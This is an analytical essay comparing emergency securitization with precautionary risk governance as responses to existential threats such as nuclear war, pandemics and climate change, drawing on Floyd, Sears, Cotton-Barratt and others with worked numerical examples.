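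Floyd develops this duty in a later book, *The Duty to Secure* (2024). In the chapter *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, she argues that a state has an overriding duty to protect people in its territory from an objective existential threat, provided that securitization is otherwise justified. Another chapter extends the idea to the United Nations Security Council. Floyd thinks that the UN Charter amounts to a social contract between the Council and the people of the world, and that the Council must therefore act when the conditions hold and no other protector is available. She thinks the existing norm of a "responsibility to protect" doesn't go far enough, partly because it doesn't cover threats that nobody intends.

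The criminologist Ian Loader, a critic in the 2022 symposium, doubts that anyone in an emergency would stop to work through such a list. Floyd replies that there is often more time than people remember. In Britain, two weeks passed between when the prime minister first advised people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and when lockdown took legal effect. Governments have had decades to think about most of the threats Sears discusses.

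Slow threats cause a different problem, because they may not endanger survival until later. In *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*, an early essay for the website E-International Relations, Floyd applied a shorter version of her criteria to climate change. She concluded that Western societies could not yet justify securitizing it, because it did not yet threaten their survival, though she noted that low-lying island states such as Tuvalu might be in a different position. She suspected that climate change would become an existential threat at some threshold and warned that the world might soon cross it.

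But cutting emissions does the most good well before any such threshold. If governments have to wait until the danger is clearly existential, the ice sheets may already be melting irreversibly, and emergency measures may be unlikely to succeed. So Floyd's conditions can forbid emergency action on a slow danger until it is too late to work.

### Who would speak for humanity

Hobson and Corry think the first problem with existential security is its referent object, the thing to be protected, which is humanity. People have disagreed for centuries about who counts as fully human, and those with power have often excluded others as "savages" who belonged to nature. Treating humanity as a single endangered population can also hide large differences between its members, such as those between the people of Tuvalu and people in the rich countries that did most to warm the planet.

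Lewis-Jones unintentionally illustrates the problem. In his version of existential security, he dismisses the value of any future in which "advanced civilisation" has collapsed, but people who already live without much of what he would call advanced might want a say in that judgement.

Hobson and Corry also recall the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply. Someone who could define humanity and decide how to protect it would have that power over the whole world. They fear that a global security elite would exercise this power within the existing hierarchy of states, and that the interests of the strongest would be mistaken for everyone's interests. Governments have justified wars in the name of humanity and civilization before.

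Part of this objection applies to any policy for the whole species, including a worldwide programme of precaution, because someone has to choose the precautions. Emergency politics makes the problem worse because it leaves people less time to object that they were not consulted.

Floyd's conditions answer some of the worry. A government that invokes humanity to weaken a rival lacks the right intention, and one that sacrifices a minority for the sake of the species may violate the human rights that her theory protects. Her account of the just referent also separates human beings from civilization, which Sears groups together. Human beings deserve protection because they have value in themselves, whereas a civilization is a social order that deserves it only if it meets the basic needs of its members and respects those of outsiders. A world order that keeps many people in misery might not qualify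 for protection.

But Floyd does not require legitimate authority. She leaves it out because she wants her theory to cover actors other than states, and she thinks the requirements of a just referent and right intention already guard against self-serving emergencies. In the symposium, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale relies on this omission to argue that Black Lives Matter could securitize white supremacy without claiming to represent all African Americans. Leaving out authority seems attractive when a group resists a state that has failed it, but less so when a single government or private group takes drastic action on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of it. Under Floyd's conditions, such an actor could be sincere, well informed and fully justified without having consulted anyone.

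The duty she describes falls to the Security Council, which is hardly impartial. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes another paper in which Sears asked which states have national capabilities that could threaten humanity through nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence. He found three: China, Russia and the United States. Each has a veto in the Council, so the Council cannot act against the states Sears considers most able to destroy humanity unless they agree.

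### Applying a grammar made for states to the planet

Sears assumes that the logic of security stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry doubt this, because the logic has a particular history. From about 1940, governments, especially that of the United States, began to replace ministries of war with institutions for "national security", and the Cold War shaped what the term came to mean. Wæver's theory was a simplified model of how people used the word "security" under those conditions. Applying the model to the whole planet may carry over its other features, including the division into "us" and "them" and the assumption that a sovereign is in charge. Hobson and Corry warn that, in the worst case, existential security presupposes a world state without saying so.

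The concept of security can change despite its history, and proponents of human security have already extended it to hunger and disease. Hobson and Corry accept that the grammar of security evolves, though very slowly. They ask whether national security is obsolete for existential risks or whether scholars only wish it were. On present evidence it isn't, since governments still spend far more on armies than on preventing pandemics.

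Bernstein (2023) also replied to Sears in *Existential security and the governance challenge*, whose subtitle refers to the "antinomies of securitisation". An antinomy is a contradiction between two claims that both seem sound, and other work on existential security contains at least two such contradictions.

The first concerns motives. Existential security is supposed to replace national security as the guiding aim, but Lewis-Jones concludes that it can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. What he calls a paradox need not prevent success, since a government that dismantles warheads to protect its own cities also protects everyone else's. But it does mean that humanity's survival depends on national security thinking, which is supposed to endanger it.

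The second concerns authority. An urgent threat to everyone calls for someone who can act quickly for everyone, but governments that fear each other won't hand over that power, least of all when the stakes are highest. In his doctoral dissertation, Sears himself attributed the repeated failure of macrosecuritization to great powers fearing one another more than they feared the common threat.

Floyd's conditions are little help with either contradiction. They specify when an actor may or must securitize, but a duty to securitize doesn't ensure that any actor has the power and the will to do it.

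### Emergency measures without an obvious limit

Hobson and Corry's last objection is that if security covers risks as well as threats, it is hard to say where governments' emergency measures should stop. Action against a threat has a target, whereas almost any laboratory, technology or scientific paper might be among the conditions that make some catastrophe possible. Hobson and Corry warn of a "total risk-security" and see a sign of it in Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet.

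Floyd's theory requires a danger to be sufficiently likely, not merely possible, before it counts as a just reason for emergency action. This seems to be a good answer, but many existential threats are unlikely in any given year. Suppose the yearly chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war is one in a thousand. If that is too low to count, her theory rules out emergency action against the danger that most worries Sears and Lewis-Jones. If it counts because so much is at stake, a supporter of emergency powers can make the same argument for a chance of one in a million, and the requirement then rules out little.

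Proportionality has a similar weakness. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 present lives on average, so it is plainly disproportionate if it causes 100,000 deaths. But Lewis-Jones, like many writers on existential risk, also counts future generations, who might number in the trillions. With even one trillion of them included, the same programme saves a million lives on average and easily passes the test. Floyd's necessity condition is less vulnerable because it compares measures with one another. However valuable humanity's future may be, a government may not use a harmful measure when a gentler one would work as well.

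She also requires emergency measures to end when the threat is gone. This works for an epidemic, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a hydrogen bomb, and Sears expects protection to continue across generations. A just securitization of nuclear weapons might therefore never have to end.

The legal scholar Fiona de Londras, another critic in the symposium, says something similar happened with terrorism. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every member state to criminalize the financing of terrorism and set up a committee to monitor compliance. Later resolutions required states to collect data on airline passengers and build biometric databases. The Council meant most of these changes to be permanent. De Londras points out that measures without a time limit hardly count as exceptional, so a theory for judging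 only exceptional measures can't be applied to them, although they have altered people's rights worldwide.

Floyd accepts the criticism. She began with the most harmful measures because they are the hardest to justify, and she isn't sure that one theory can also cover milder, more permanent measures. Restraint and resilience consist mostly of these milder measures, so a large part of existential security falls outside her conditions. She suggests that principles for security as management would have to put more weight on fair procedures and on whether the audience consents to the measures.

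## The case for precaution and resilience against slow and uncertain catastrophes

Supporters of risk governance argue that it suits slow catastrophes with many causes better than emergency politics does. They can argue that such dangers often have no enemy behind them, that they do harm through many interacting conditions, that they take longer to develop than an emergency can hold people's attention, and that preparing for one often helps against others.

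### Harm that nobody intends

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort extinction risks by origin into seven kinds. Only two involve people who mean to cause harm: malicious risks, such as terrorists releasing an engineered virus, and conflict risks, such as war. Natural risks, such as asteroids, arise without human involvement. Accident risks come from small groups who know that something could go wrong, and unseen risks from small groups who don't. In a latent risk, large numbers of people do damage without realizing it, as they did in the early decades of burning fossil fuels. In a commons risk, they know about the damage but carry on because each gains from the activity while everyone shares the harm.

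The idea of defence against an enemy fits a commons risk especially badly. A country's own motorists, farmers and power companies help warm the planet. Its government can change what they pay for fuel and what they are allowed to build, but it can't defeat them as it would an enemy.

War and terrorism are only two of the seven categories, yet they could easily account for most of the total risk. But background conditions matter for these threats too, since a false alarm can start a nuclear war only if a government keeps missiles ready to launch on warning.

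### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. That September a slightly stronger one struck near Christchurch, New Zealand, and killed nobody directly. Haiti's capital had many badly built concrete houses, and far more people lived close to the fault.

Disaster researchers explain such differences by dividing risk into three parts. The hazard is the event or process that can do damage, here the earthquake. Vulnerability is whatever makes people or systems susceptible to that damage, such as weak concrete. Exposure is the extent of contact between the two, such as the number of people living where the ground shakes.

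Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this division to threats to humanity and write it as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Risk can be written as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Liu and colleagues explain that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". If any of the three factors is zero, there is no risk, as when an earthquake strikes an empty desert. Nobody can put reliable numbers into this formula, but it shows that a government can lower the risk by reducing whichever factor it can influence.

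Vulnerability and exposure are close to what Corry calls constitutive causes. Liu and colleagues sort both into four types by how they arise. Three of the vulnerability types correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

| Type | How it arises | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | From being human and living on Earth | People need a steady supply of food, water and air | Asteroids cross the Earth's orbit |
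| Passive | From failing to act (omission), or as an indirect effect of other activities | No country has a working asteroid defence | Overfishing runs down food stocks |
| Active | From careless action (negligence), or as a direct effect of other activities | Farmers worldwide rely on a few uniform staple crops | Farming and deforestation damage local ecosystems |
| Intentional | From a deliberate choice | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on warning | States keep nuclear and biological weapons as a deterrent |

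The types suggest different remedies. Governments cannot end the human need for food, but they can pay for asteroid defences or encourage farmers to grow more varied crops. Intentional vulnerabilities are harder to remove because somebody wants them. Liu and colleagues cite the theorist Kenneth Boulding's point that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if they had no chance of going off.

The "boring" apocalypse of the title is a collapse without a spectacular cause. In a world that has exhausted much of its soil, depends on three crops and no longer trusts its governments, a moderate drought might cause a collapse that even a severe one could not have caused a century earlier. Researchers who look only for enormous hazards would miss this danger. They might also recommend a simple technical fix, such as more vaccine factories, which politicians could present as evidence that they had dealt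 with the problem.

The weakness of this approach is its breadth. Its contributing conditions include inequality, urbanization and bad institutions, and Liu and colleagues don't estimate how much each adds to the chance of extinction. The historical collapses they draw on were regional, and people elsewhere survived. So the approach is more useful for finding neglected conditions than for deciding which to fix first.

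A single-purpose agency may miss a danger that affects several systems at once. In *A system under stress*, the conclusion to the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 risk report, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape criticize governments for assigning forests, oceans and emissions to separate agencies. The loss of a rainforest affects climate, food and water together.

### Preparations that work against several hazards

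A large volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or an asteroid impact could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests, and food reserves would help after any of them. Suppose the chances of these disasters in the next century are 17, 5 and 1 per cent, and that they are independent. An agency responsible only for asteroids might refuse to pay for reserves it had a 1 per cent chance of needing. A government that considered all three disasters would put the chance of needing them at about 22 per cent (1 − 0.83 × 0.95 × 0.99).

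Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) give roughly the same figure for volcanoes in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a report from the United Nations disaster agency and the International Science Council. They put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century, and note that no global fund exists specifically to prepare for such an eruption.

Stauffer and colleagues started from the two organizations' existing catalogue of 302 hazards and surveyed specialists in groups linked to the UN agency about which ones could escalate into a global catastrophe, and how. They used 254 of the responses and scored each hazard by the percentage of people giving an opinion who thought it could escalate that far. International armed conflict scored 100 per cent, with all 26 people saying yes, while flash floods scored 49 per cent, with 38 saying yes and 39 saying no.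 The team dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, and consulted experts online once before the survey and once after it.

The ten hazards with the highest agreement were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards from internet-connected devices
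- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Respondents also named climate change and artificial intelligence, which the catalogue did not include. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as processes that can create or worsen many other hazards.

The survey measured agreement, not likelihood or severity, and some of the results are odd. Harmful algal blooms made the list and asteroid impacts did not, although it is hard to see how toxic algae could kill a tenth of humanity. The minimum of five responses is also low. Five people answering by coin toss would all say yes about 3 per cent of the time. In a catalogue of 302 hazards, that could produce several perfect scores by luck. Governments should not use the list to decide how to divide their money, though it is a reasonable guide to what disaster specialists worry about.

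Stauffer and colleagues make more use of what the hazards have in common. Many of them grow exponentially, cross borders, overwhelm emergency services and weaken the trust that countries need to cooperate. They infer that measures against one hazard may therefore work against others, including hazards nobody has thought of yet. This seems right for food reserves, backup communications and early warning. It is less true of specialized supplies, since a stockpile of vaccines does not help in a blackout. The survey did not test how well preparations for one hazard work against others.

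### Attention between emergencies

An emergency can raise a lot of money quickly, but protection against a slow danger may need funding for fifty years. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) offers some evidence of how governments handle such long-term dangers. In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for artificial intelligence or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, while others came from companies and civil society groups. The interviews, which lasted 30 to 80 minutes, covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them and what stood in the way.

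Nathan and Hyams found four themes in the answers: scepticism about present arrangements, realism about power politics, belief in the influence of individual officials, and hope for governance by bodies outside government. The scepticism was widespread, and several people described a system that reacts to disasters but does little before them. A senior epidemiologist who had advised governments said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggled to get stable funding from year to year, partly because politicians regarded emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. In late 2019, months before COVID-19 spread globally, the epidemiologist feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, much as the United States had done with homeland security after September 11.

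Another interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, and thought lack of time might explain short-term policy as much as bad incentives do. If so, a standing programme has an advantage, because it can continue without a minister thinking about it every week.

But risk governance suffers from fading attention too, since the public health agencies that couldn't get stable funding were standing programmes. The best reply in the interviews came from a health security specialist, who said that policies gain momentum and that an area becomes harder to cut once it has money and some internal coherence. This suggests that supporters of precaution should try to write it into laws and long-term budgets while attention is high, which may well be just after an emergency.

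The interviewees disagreed about whether the phrase "global catastrophic risk" helps. One said it scared senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", while another hoped to use "global catastrophic risk" with a general in a few years without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". Even milder words cause trouble. When a health ministry asks for money for "preparedness", the treasury may ask what the word means and what return to expect.

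Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, and they don't claim that the group represents policymakers in general. The interviews are evidence of how some well-placed people see the problem, but don't measure how quickly attention fades.

Governments can sometimes avoid the problem by agreeing in advance on what will trigger action, as they have with asteroids. Mineur and colleagues note that an international response begins when the chance of an impact exceeds 1 per cent. The asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed that threshold in January 2025. Astronomers alerted the United Nations and kept observing it, without anyone having to declare an emergency, and the estimated chance rose to about 3 per cent before falling almost to zero within weeks. No such arrangement exists for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards, which Mineur and colleagues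 consider far more likely than an impact. One difficulty is that astronomers can calculate an orbit much more precisely than climate scientists can predict when a current will fail.

### Three chances to stop an extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover. Humanity dies out only if all three fail. The probability of extinction from a given risk is therefore

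p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response then fails too, and e is the chance that resilience fails after both.

Assume for illustration a 10 per cent chance that prevention fails, a 20 per cent chance that response then fails, and a 5 per cent chance that resilience then fails too. The probability of extinction is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of the three chances lowers it to 0.05 per cent. But equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Cutting two points from the chance that prevention fails lowers the probability of extinction to 0.08 per cent, while cutting two points from the chance that resilience fails lowers it to 0.06 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise governments to ask which chance they can halve most cheaply.

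The first improvements to a neglected layer are usually the cheapest, so a large budget should normally cover all three layers. Large asteroids are an exception because an impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe. Spending on response would do little, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. A small budget may also do the most good if it is spent on a single layer.

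This is a strong argument against relying on emergency action. A government that waits for an emergency works mainly on response and neglects the two layers it has to build in advance.

### When defences fail together

The formula is correct even when failures are linked, because g and e are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have failed. But it gives the wrong result if linked layers are estimated separately. Suppose engineers find that emergency food production fails in 5 per cent of tests, but all the tests take place with the power on. If the disasters that defeat the response also always destroy the grid, and food production depends on it, the true value of e is 100 per cent. The probability of extinction is then 2 per cent, 20 times the original figure.

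A war could weaken all three layers at once. Suppose a major war is under way in one decade out of ten, and the layers' average failure rates are still 10, 20 and 5 per cent.

| | Decade without a major war | Decade with one | Average over all decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 5.6% | 50% | 10% |
| Response fails | 13.3% | 80% | 20% |
| Resilience fails | 2.2% | 30% | 5% |
| All three fail | 0.02% | 12% | 1.2% |

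The average chance of extinction per decade is now 1.2 per cent, about 12 times the estimate based on the separate averages, and almost all of it comes from the war decades. A treaty that halves the rate at which responses fail in peacetime but collapses in wartime would leave the average almost unchanged. Halving the frequency of major wars would cut the average to about 0.6 per cent.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between layers of defence out of their calculation, but they warn about "risk factors" that weaken several layers without threatening extinction themselves. Their example of a compound failure is the 1977 runway collision on Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced aircraft to divert there, and the crowding meant that planes had to taxi along the runway. Linked failures partly strengthen the case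 for precaution, because they give governments a reason to work on conditions that affect several defences, such as the risk of war. They also mean that a country with three layers of defence may be much less safe than the number of layers suggests.

### Deciding without known probabilities

For many dangers, nobody knows c, g or e. Humanity has never gone extinct, so we have no record from which to estimate a failure rate, and nobody can list a risk they haven't identified.

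Defenders can reply that some of the advice still holds when the probabilities are unknown. Halving one layer's failure rate halves the total risk, whether that total was 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent. But a finance ministry also has to decide how much to spend, and the absolute reduction is a thousand times larger in the first case. The case for measures that help against many hazards, or that are worth having anyway, depends less on the exact figures.

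Emergency politics has the same problem, since Floyd's conditions require someone to judge that a threat is sufficiently likely. A mistaken judgement may also do more harm there, because suspending civil liberties over a false alarm hurts people, while storing grain that is never needed wastes money.

### Precaution on both sides of a choice

Precaution is meant to guide decisions when probabilities are unknown, but it can forbid both an action and its alternative. It seems to rule out a nuclear reactor because the reactor might melt down. If the alternative is a coal plant, precaution rules that out too, because the plant would warm the climate and pollute the air. Similarly, keeping nuclear explosives might one day allow us to deflect an asteroid, but it could also make nuclear war more likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle are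 paralysing for this reason.

Defenders reply that precaution needs a more exact rule. One candidate is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stephen Gardiner's proposal to use it only under four conditions: reliable probabilities are unavailable, decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Another is minimax regret, which compares each option with the best available choice in every scenario and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

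The two rules can lead to different decisions. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and officials could treat it with iron acetate. Scientists disagree about whether this will save the lake, but they know that the chemical will harm animals that drink there. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
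|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of treatment is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. To apply minimax regret, officials compare each result with the better one in the same column. Treatment falls short by at most 5 points, while doing nothing can fall short by as much as 7, so this rule favours treatment. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case and prefers maximin. Others prefer minimax regret because it also counts the benefits that people lose by holding back.

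David Resnik offers a looser reply, asking only for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Reasonable measures are, among other things, effective, proportionate to the threat and consistent with how people treat similar dangers. This avoids paralysis, because officials have to compare the dangers of acting and of not acting, but it leaves much more to their judgement. They can sometimes avoid the trade-off by choosing policies with a second benefit. Burning less coal, for example, makes city air cleaner even if the climate turns out to be less sensitive than scientists fear.

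### Events that nobody could survive

Resilience offers little protection against some hazards. Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter if a physics experiment makes this part of space uninhabitable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet. In such cases e is close to 100 per cent, which raises the assumed chance of extinction from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent.

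The formula already allows for this, since it directs money away from a layer that can't be improved. Risk governance includes prevention, so a government can still restrict a dangerous experiment. Nobody can currently prevent a gamma-ray burst, even with emergency powers.

An intelligent adversary poses a more serious difficulty. Someone who wants to kill everyone can look for the shelters and plan around the food stores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an agency risk and include a hostile artificial intelligence among the possible agents. The language of threat and defence fits such risks well, and resilience helps against them only if the adversary can't anticipate it.

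The value of shelters is uncertain even against survivable disasters. Karim Jebari has proposed isolated underground refuges with permanent crews, but Nick Beckstead argues that such refuges would add little because submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. Some critics also object that resilience shifts responsibility onto the people in danger.

### Trading extinction against other goals

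Ordinary risk management permits trade-offs, such as accepting some road deaths in exchange for easier travel. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer argue in *The need for a new narrative* that such trade-offs are wrong for existential risks, because any trade-off means accepting a possibility of extinction. They also think standard risk assessment is unsuitable for these risks, because it assumes losses with clear limits and tends to ignore extreme cases.

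This is a good objection to weighing extinction like any other loss, but not to risk governance as a whole. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer themselves suggest a version of the precautionary principle and fixed limits, both compatible with riskification. Their ban on trade-offs is also too strict to follow literally. Governments can't reduce the chance of extinction to zero, and a measure against one existential risk may increase another, as with nuclear explosives kept for use against asteroids.

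A limit on total risk is more workable and would also give Sears most of what he needs. But the limit has to be above zero, and scientists can't calculate how much risk of extinction people ought to accept.

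## The objection that risk management takes catastrophe out of politics

How much risk people ought to accept is a political question, and critics say that risk management tends to hide it. They call the result depoliticization, meaning that an issue drops out of open dispute over values, interests and responsibility. The word covers three charges that critics often make together:

- **Delegation:** politicians hand choices about values to experts, who present them as findings.
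- **Technical recasting:** officials treat the effects of an economic or political system as a fault that better equipment or prices can correct.
- **Offloading:** governments leave the people in danger to protect themselves.

Suppose a river town keeps flooding. Delegation would mean letting an engineering agency set the height of a new wall by a formula that residents never see. Technical recasting would mean buying pumps while ignoring the developers who paved over the marsh upstream. Offloading would mean handing out leaflets about sandbags while cutting the flood budget. Each can happen without the others. For example, an elected council could vote for the leaflets after a fierce public debate, and an expert panel could conclude that the developers should pay.

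### How apocalyptic language might lead to modest policy

Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, ask, like Corry, why alarming talk about climate change has not led to emergency measures. Corry answered that the speakers had mostly been asking for long-term precautions. Methmann and Rothe argue that the frightening language itself helps to produce modest policy, which in turn depends on it for authority.

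They analysed the metaphors and storylines in texts from three fields of climate policy.

| Field | Texts | Main policies in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation (cutting emissions) | Publications by Greenpeace, the OECD, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization, the World Economic Forum and UN agencies | Clean technology and carbon markets |
| Adaptation | Publications by the UN Development Programme, the World Bank, the World Resources Institute, the Global Humanitarian Forum and the Up in Smoke Coalition | Preparedness and resilient communities |
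| Security | 72 speeches by national delegates in the UN Security Council's 2007 debate on climate change | Mitigation and adaptation as ways to prevent conflict |

The Security Council was the hardest test for their argument, because exceptional measures are most likely there.

The 1992 climate convention aimed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", which describes the danger as something people do. Later documents mostly used the phrase "dangerous climate change", as if the danger came from the climate. Methmann and Rothe think such language turned warming into an enemy outside humanity. Speakers also used biblical images of famine, disease and exodus, and described the threat as unpredictable or even unthinkable.

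If the enemy is outside humanity, there is nobody to fight. One delegate told the Security Council that this was "not a struggle against anyone". Such a large danger also makes politicians look too weak to deal with it, and several of the documents complain that leaders and voters know about the problem but don't act. Technology then seems to be the solution, which for Methmann and Rothe includes carbon markets and other policy mechanisms as well as machines.

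They use Christianity to illustrate the influence in the other direction. Believers who thought the Last Judgment might come tomorrow had a good reason to confess today. Similarly, carbon accounts and village disaster plans might attract little interest if nobody associated them with a catastrophe.

The texts show that apocalyptic language and modest policy occur together, but not that either causes the other. Methmann and Rothe chose international organizations partly because these rarely take extreme positions, so one would expect the organizations to recommend modest measures whatever language they used. Governments also had simpler reasons to avoid drastic measures, such as the cost of giving up coal. A better test would compare countries whose leaders use apocalyptic language with similar countries whose leaders don't.

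Some supporters of risk management want more than small steps. In *Managing climate overshoot*, Taylor, Wadhams and colleagues (2026) argue that current strategies are too slow to keep the climate from passing dangerous tipping points. They want governments to approach the problem as risk management instead of as "an incremental policy process".

### Experts and the tolerable level of harm

The climate convention commits governments to avoiding dangerous warming but doesn't give a temperature. Oels (2013), in *Rendering climate change governable by risk*, describes how politicians and scientists each left that decision to the other. In its first two reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, declined to say what level was dangerous because it considered this a value judgement for politicians, but politicians kept returning the question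 to the panel. In Cancún in 2010, governments adopted a limit of 2 °C. They could present this as a scientific threshold, although it was also a decision about whose losses to accept.

Even measurement can involve political choices. If one country has 100 million people who emit 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide each, and another has a billion people who emit 2 tonnes each, the second emits twice as much in total but only a fifth as much per person. Both comparisons are correct, but they suggest different answers about who should cut first. According to Oels, developing countries asked for calculations based on emissions per person and on the past 200 years of emissions, but the negotiators didn't seriously consider this.

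National risk registers raise the same problem on a wider scale. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* is the public version of an internal British government assessment. Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty (2012), in *National risk registers*, studied the assessments of Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland. They warned that governments presented these documents as objective and glossed over the politics in them, according to *National Risk Assessments*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The warning became more relevant after COVID-19, when some experts called for integrated assessments of this kind to guide policy.

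Ranking risks by total loss requires a political choice about how much to value each life, which research on floods or heatwaves cannot settle. Suppose a flood would kill 20 people and cost 5 billion pounds, while an equally likely heatwave would kill 2,000 people and cost 0.5 billion. If officials value each life at 2 million pounds, the flood counts as a loss of 5.04 billion and the heatwave as 4.5 billion, so the flood ranks higher. If they value each life at 3 million, the totals are 5.06 and 6.5 billion, and the heatwave ranks higher.

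In *A better foundation for national security?*, Lidén (2022) assesses the risk registers of five Nordic countries by asking whether their knowledge is reliable and whether they give the public political representation. A register can be reliable without being representative, because scientists could estimate every loss accurately and still choose a value for human life that most citizens would reject. But publishing a register can help critics, who can object to a ranking only if they know about it.

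### The dispute over managing climate overshoot

Around the turn of 2026, contributors to the journal *Dialogues on Climate Change* debated whether a framework for comparing risks can avoid delegation. Camilla Hyslop, a doctoral student at Oxford, and three colleagues had proposed a way to compare possible responses to overshoot, the period in which global temperatures are expected to exceed the 1.5 °C target before they can come down again.

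The Environmental Change Institute's *Facing climate overshoot* explains that Hyslop and her colleagues want decision-makers to consider risks to people and ecosystems as well as temperature targets. Their framework combines six factors, which cover areas such as emissions cuts, carbon removal, adaptation and emerging technologies. Users can compare portfolios of measures, and the team illustrates the method with six scenarios. Hyslop argues that governments plan mitigation and adaptation separately and so may overlook how one measure affects another.

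*In the era of overshoot, are climate risk assessments fit for purpose?* (Dyke and Bissett, 2025) gives a good reason to want such comparisons. For some time, the favoured method of removing carbon dioxide was to grow trees quickly, burn them in power stations and bury the carbon dioxide from the chimneys. On a large scale, this would use so much land and water that it could endanger food supplies and wildlife, a danger that planners would miss if they looked only at temperature.

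Another commentator called the framework "technocratic scientism", meaning that it leaves political choices to experts and uses the authority of science to conceal this. The critic points out that six factors allow many hundreds of scenarios. Even with only three values per factor, there would be 729, and six scenarios would cover less than 1 per cent of them. Whoever picks the scenarios can therefore influence which policy looks best. The critic also objects that the diagrams put different kinds of harm on common scales and show no uncertainty.

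The commentary also argues that experts who sound more certain than they should are behaving in an authoritarian way, and that this helps provoke authoritarian opposition. It contrasts them with earlier environmental campaigners, who made progress on problems such as asbestos and toxic waste by arguing openly about values.

The criticism of the scenarios is convincing, but the historical argument is weaker. Campaigners against asbestos needed medical evidence as well as strong values, and the critic offers little evidence that frameworks like this one encourage authoritarian politics. Hyslop and her colleagues had also acknowledged that no tool is free of values, and their article appeared alongside commentaries from people who disagreed. Both sides support a moratorium on solar geoengineering.

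The critic would keep calculation but use it to show how the results change with the assumptions. That seems compatible with what Hyslop wants. A government could publish the results for a wide range of scenarios and values, and leave the choice between them to elected politicians. It would still have to compare the risks somehow, because it would face trade-offs even if it refused to use a formal framework.

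### Political causes and technical repairs

In Oels's account, the climate convention treats only the emissions above a tolerable level as the problem, and leaves aside the economies and ways of life that produce them. Developing countries argued, with little success, that the cause was overconsumption in rich countries. The Kyoto Protocol then allowed industrialized countries to meet part of their targets by paying for cuts elsewhere. This makes sense if only the quantity of gas matters, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, but it means that a tonne from a village's only generator is interchangeable with a tonne from a private jet.

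Dyke and Bissett similarly worry that some diagrams may distract from the rules and goals of the economy because they show only how carbon removal or solar geoengineering would change the temperature. For instance, many poorer countries owe so much money that they can't afford to replace fossil fuels, and debt relief might help them more than new technology.

The same thing can happen in finance. In *From Planetary Hazard to Financial Stability*, a report for the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment, Sachs (2026) argues that institutions managing climate risk spend time measuring and disclosing information that doesn't help anyone make decisions. She argues that this distracts from cutting emissions, the only response that reduces the underlying hazard. A bank may protect itself by selling the loans it made to a coal company, but the company will emit just as much if another bank buys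 them. Sachs wants institutions to keep managing risk, but to separate the different responses to climate risk and match them to what each institution can do.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk also treats political questions as technical ones. They criticize the field's "techno-utopian approach", which places enormous value on a technologically advanced future. In their view, its supporters treat dangerous inventions as the result of nearly unstoppable progress and pay too little attention to the companies, armies and governments behind them. They cite Toby Ord, who considers artificial intelligence the largest existential risk of the next century but recommends research to make it safe, not measures to delay it, stop it or put it under democratic control.

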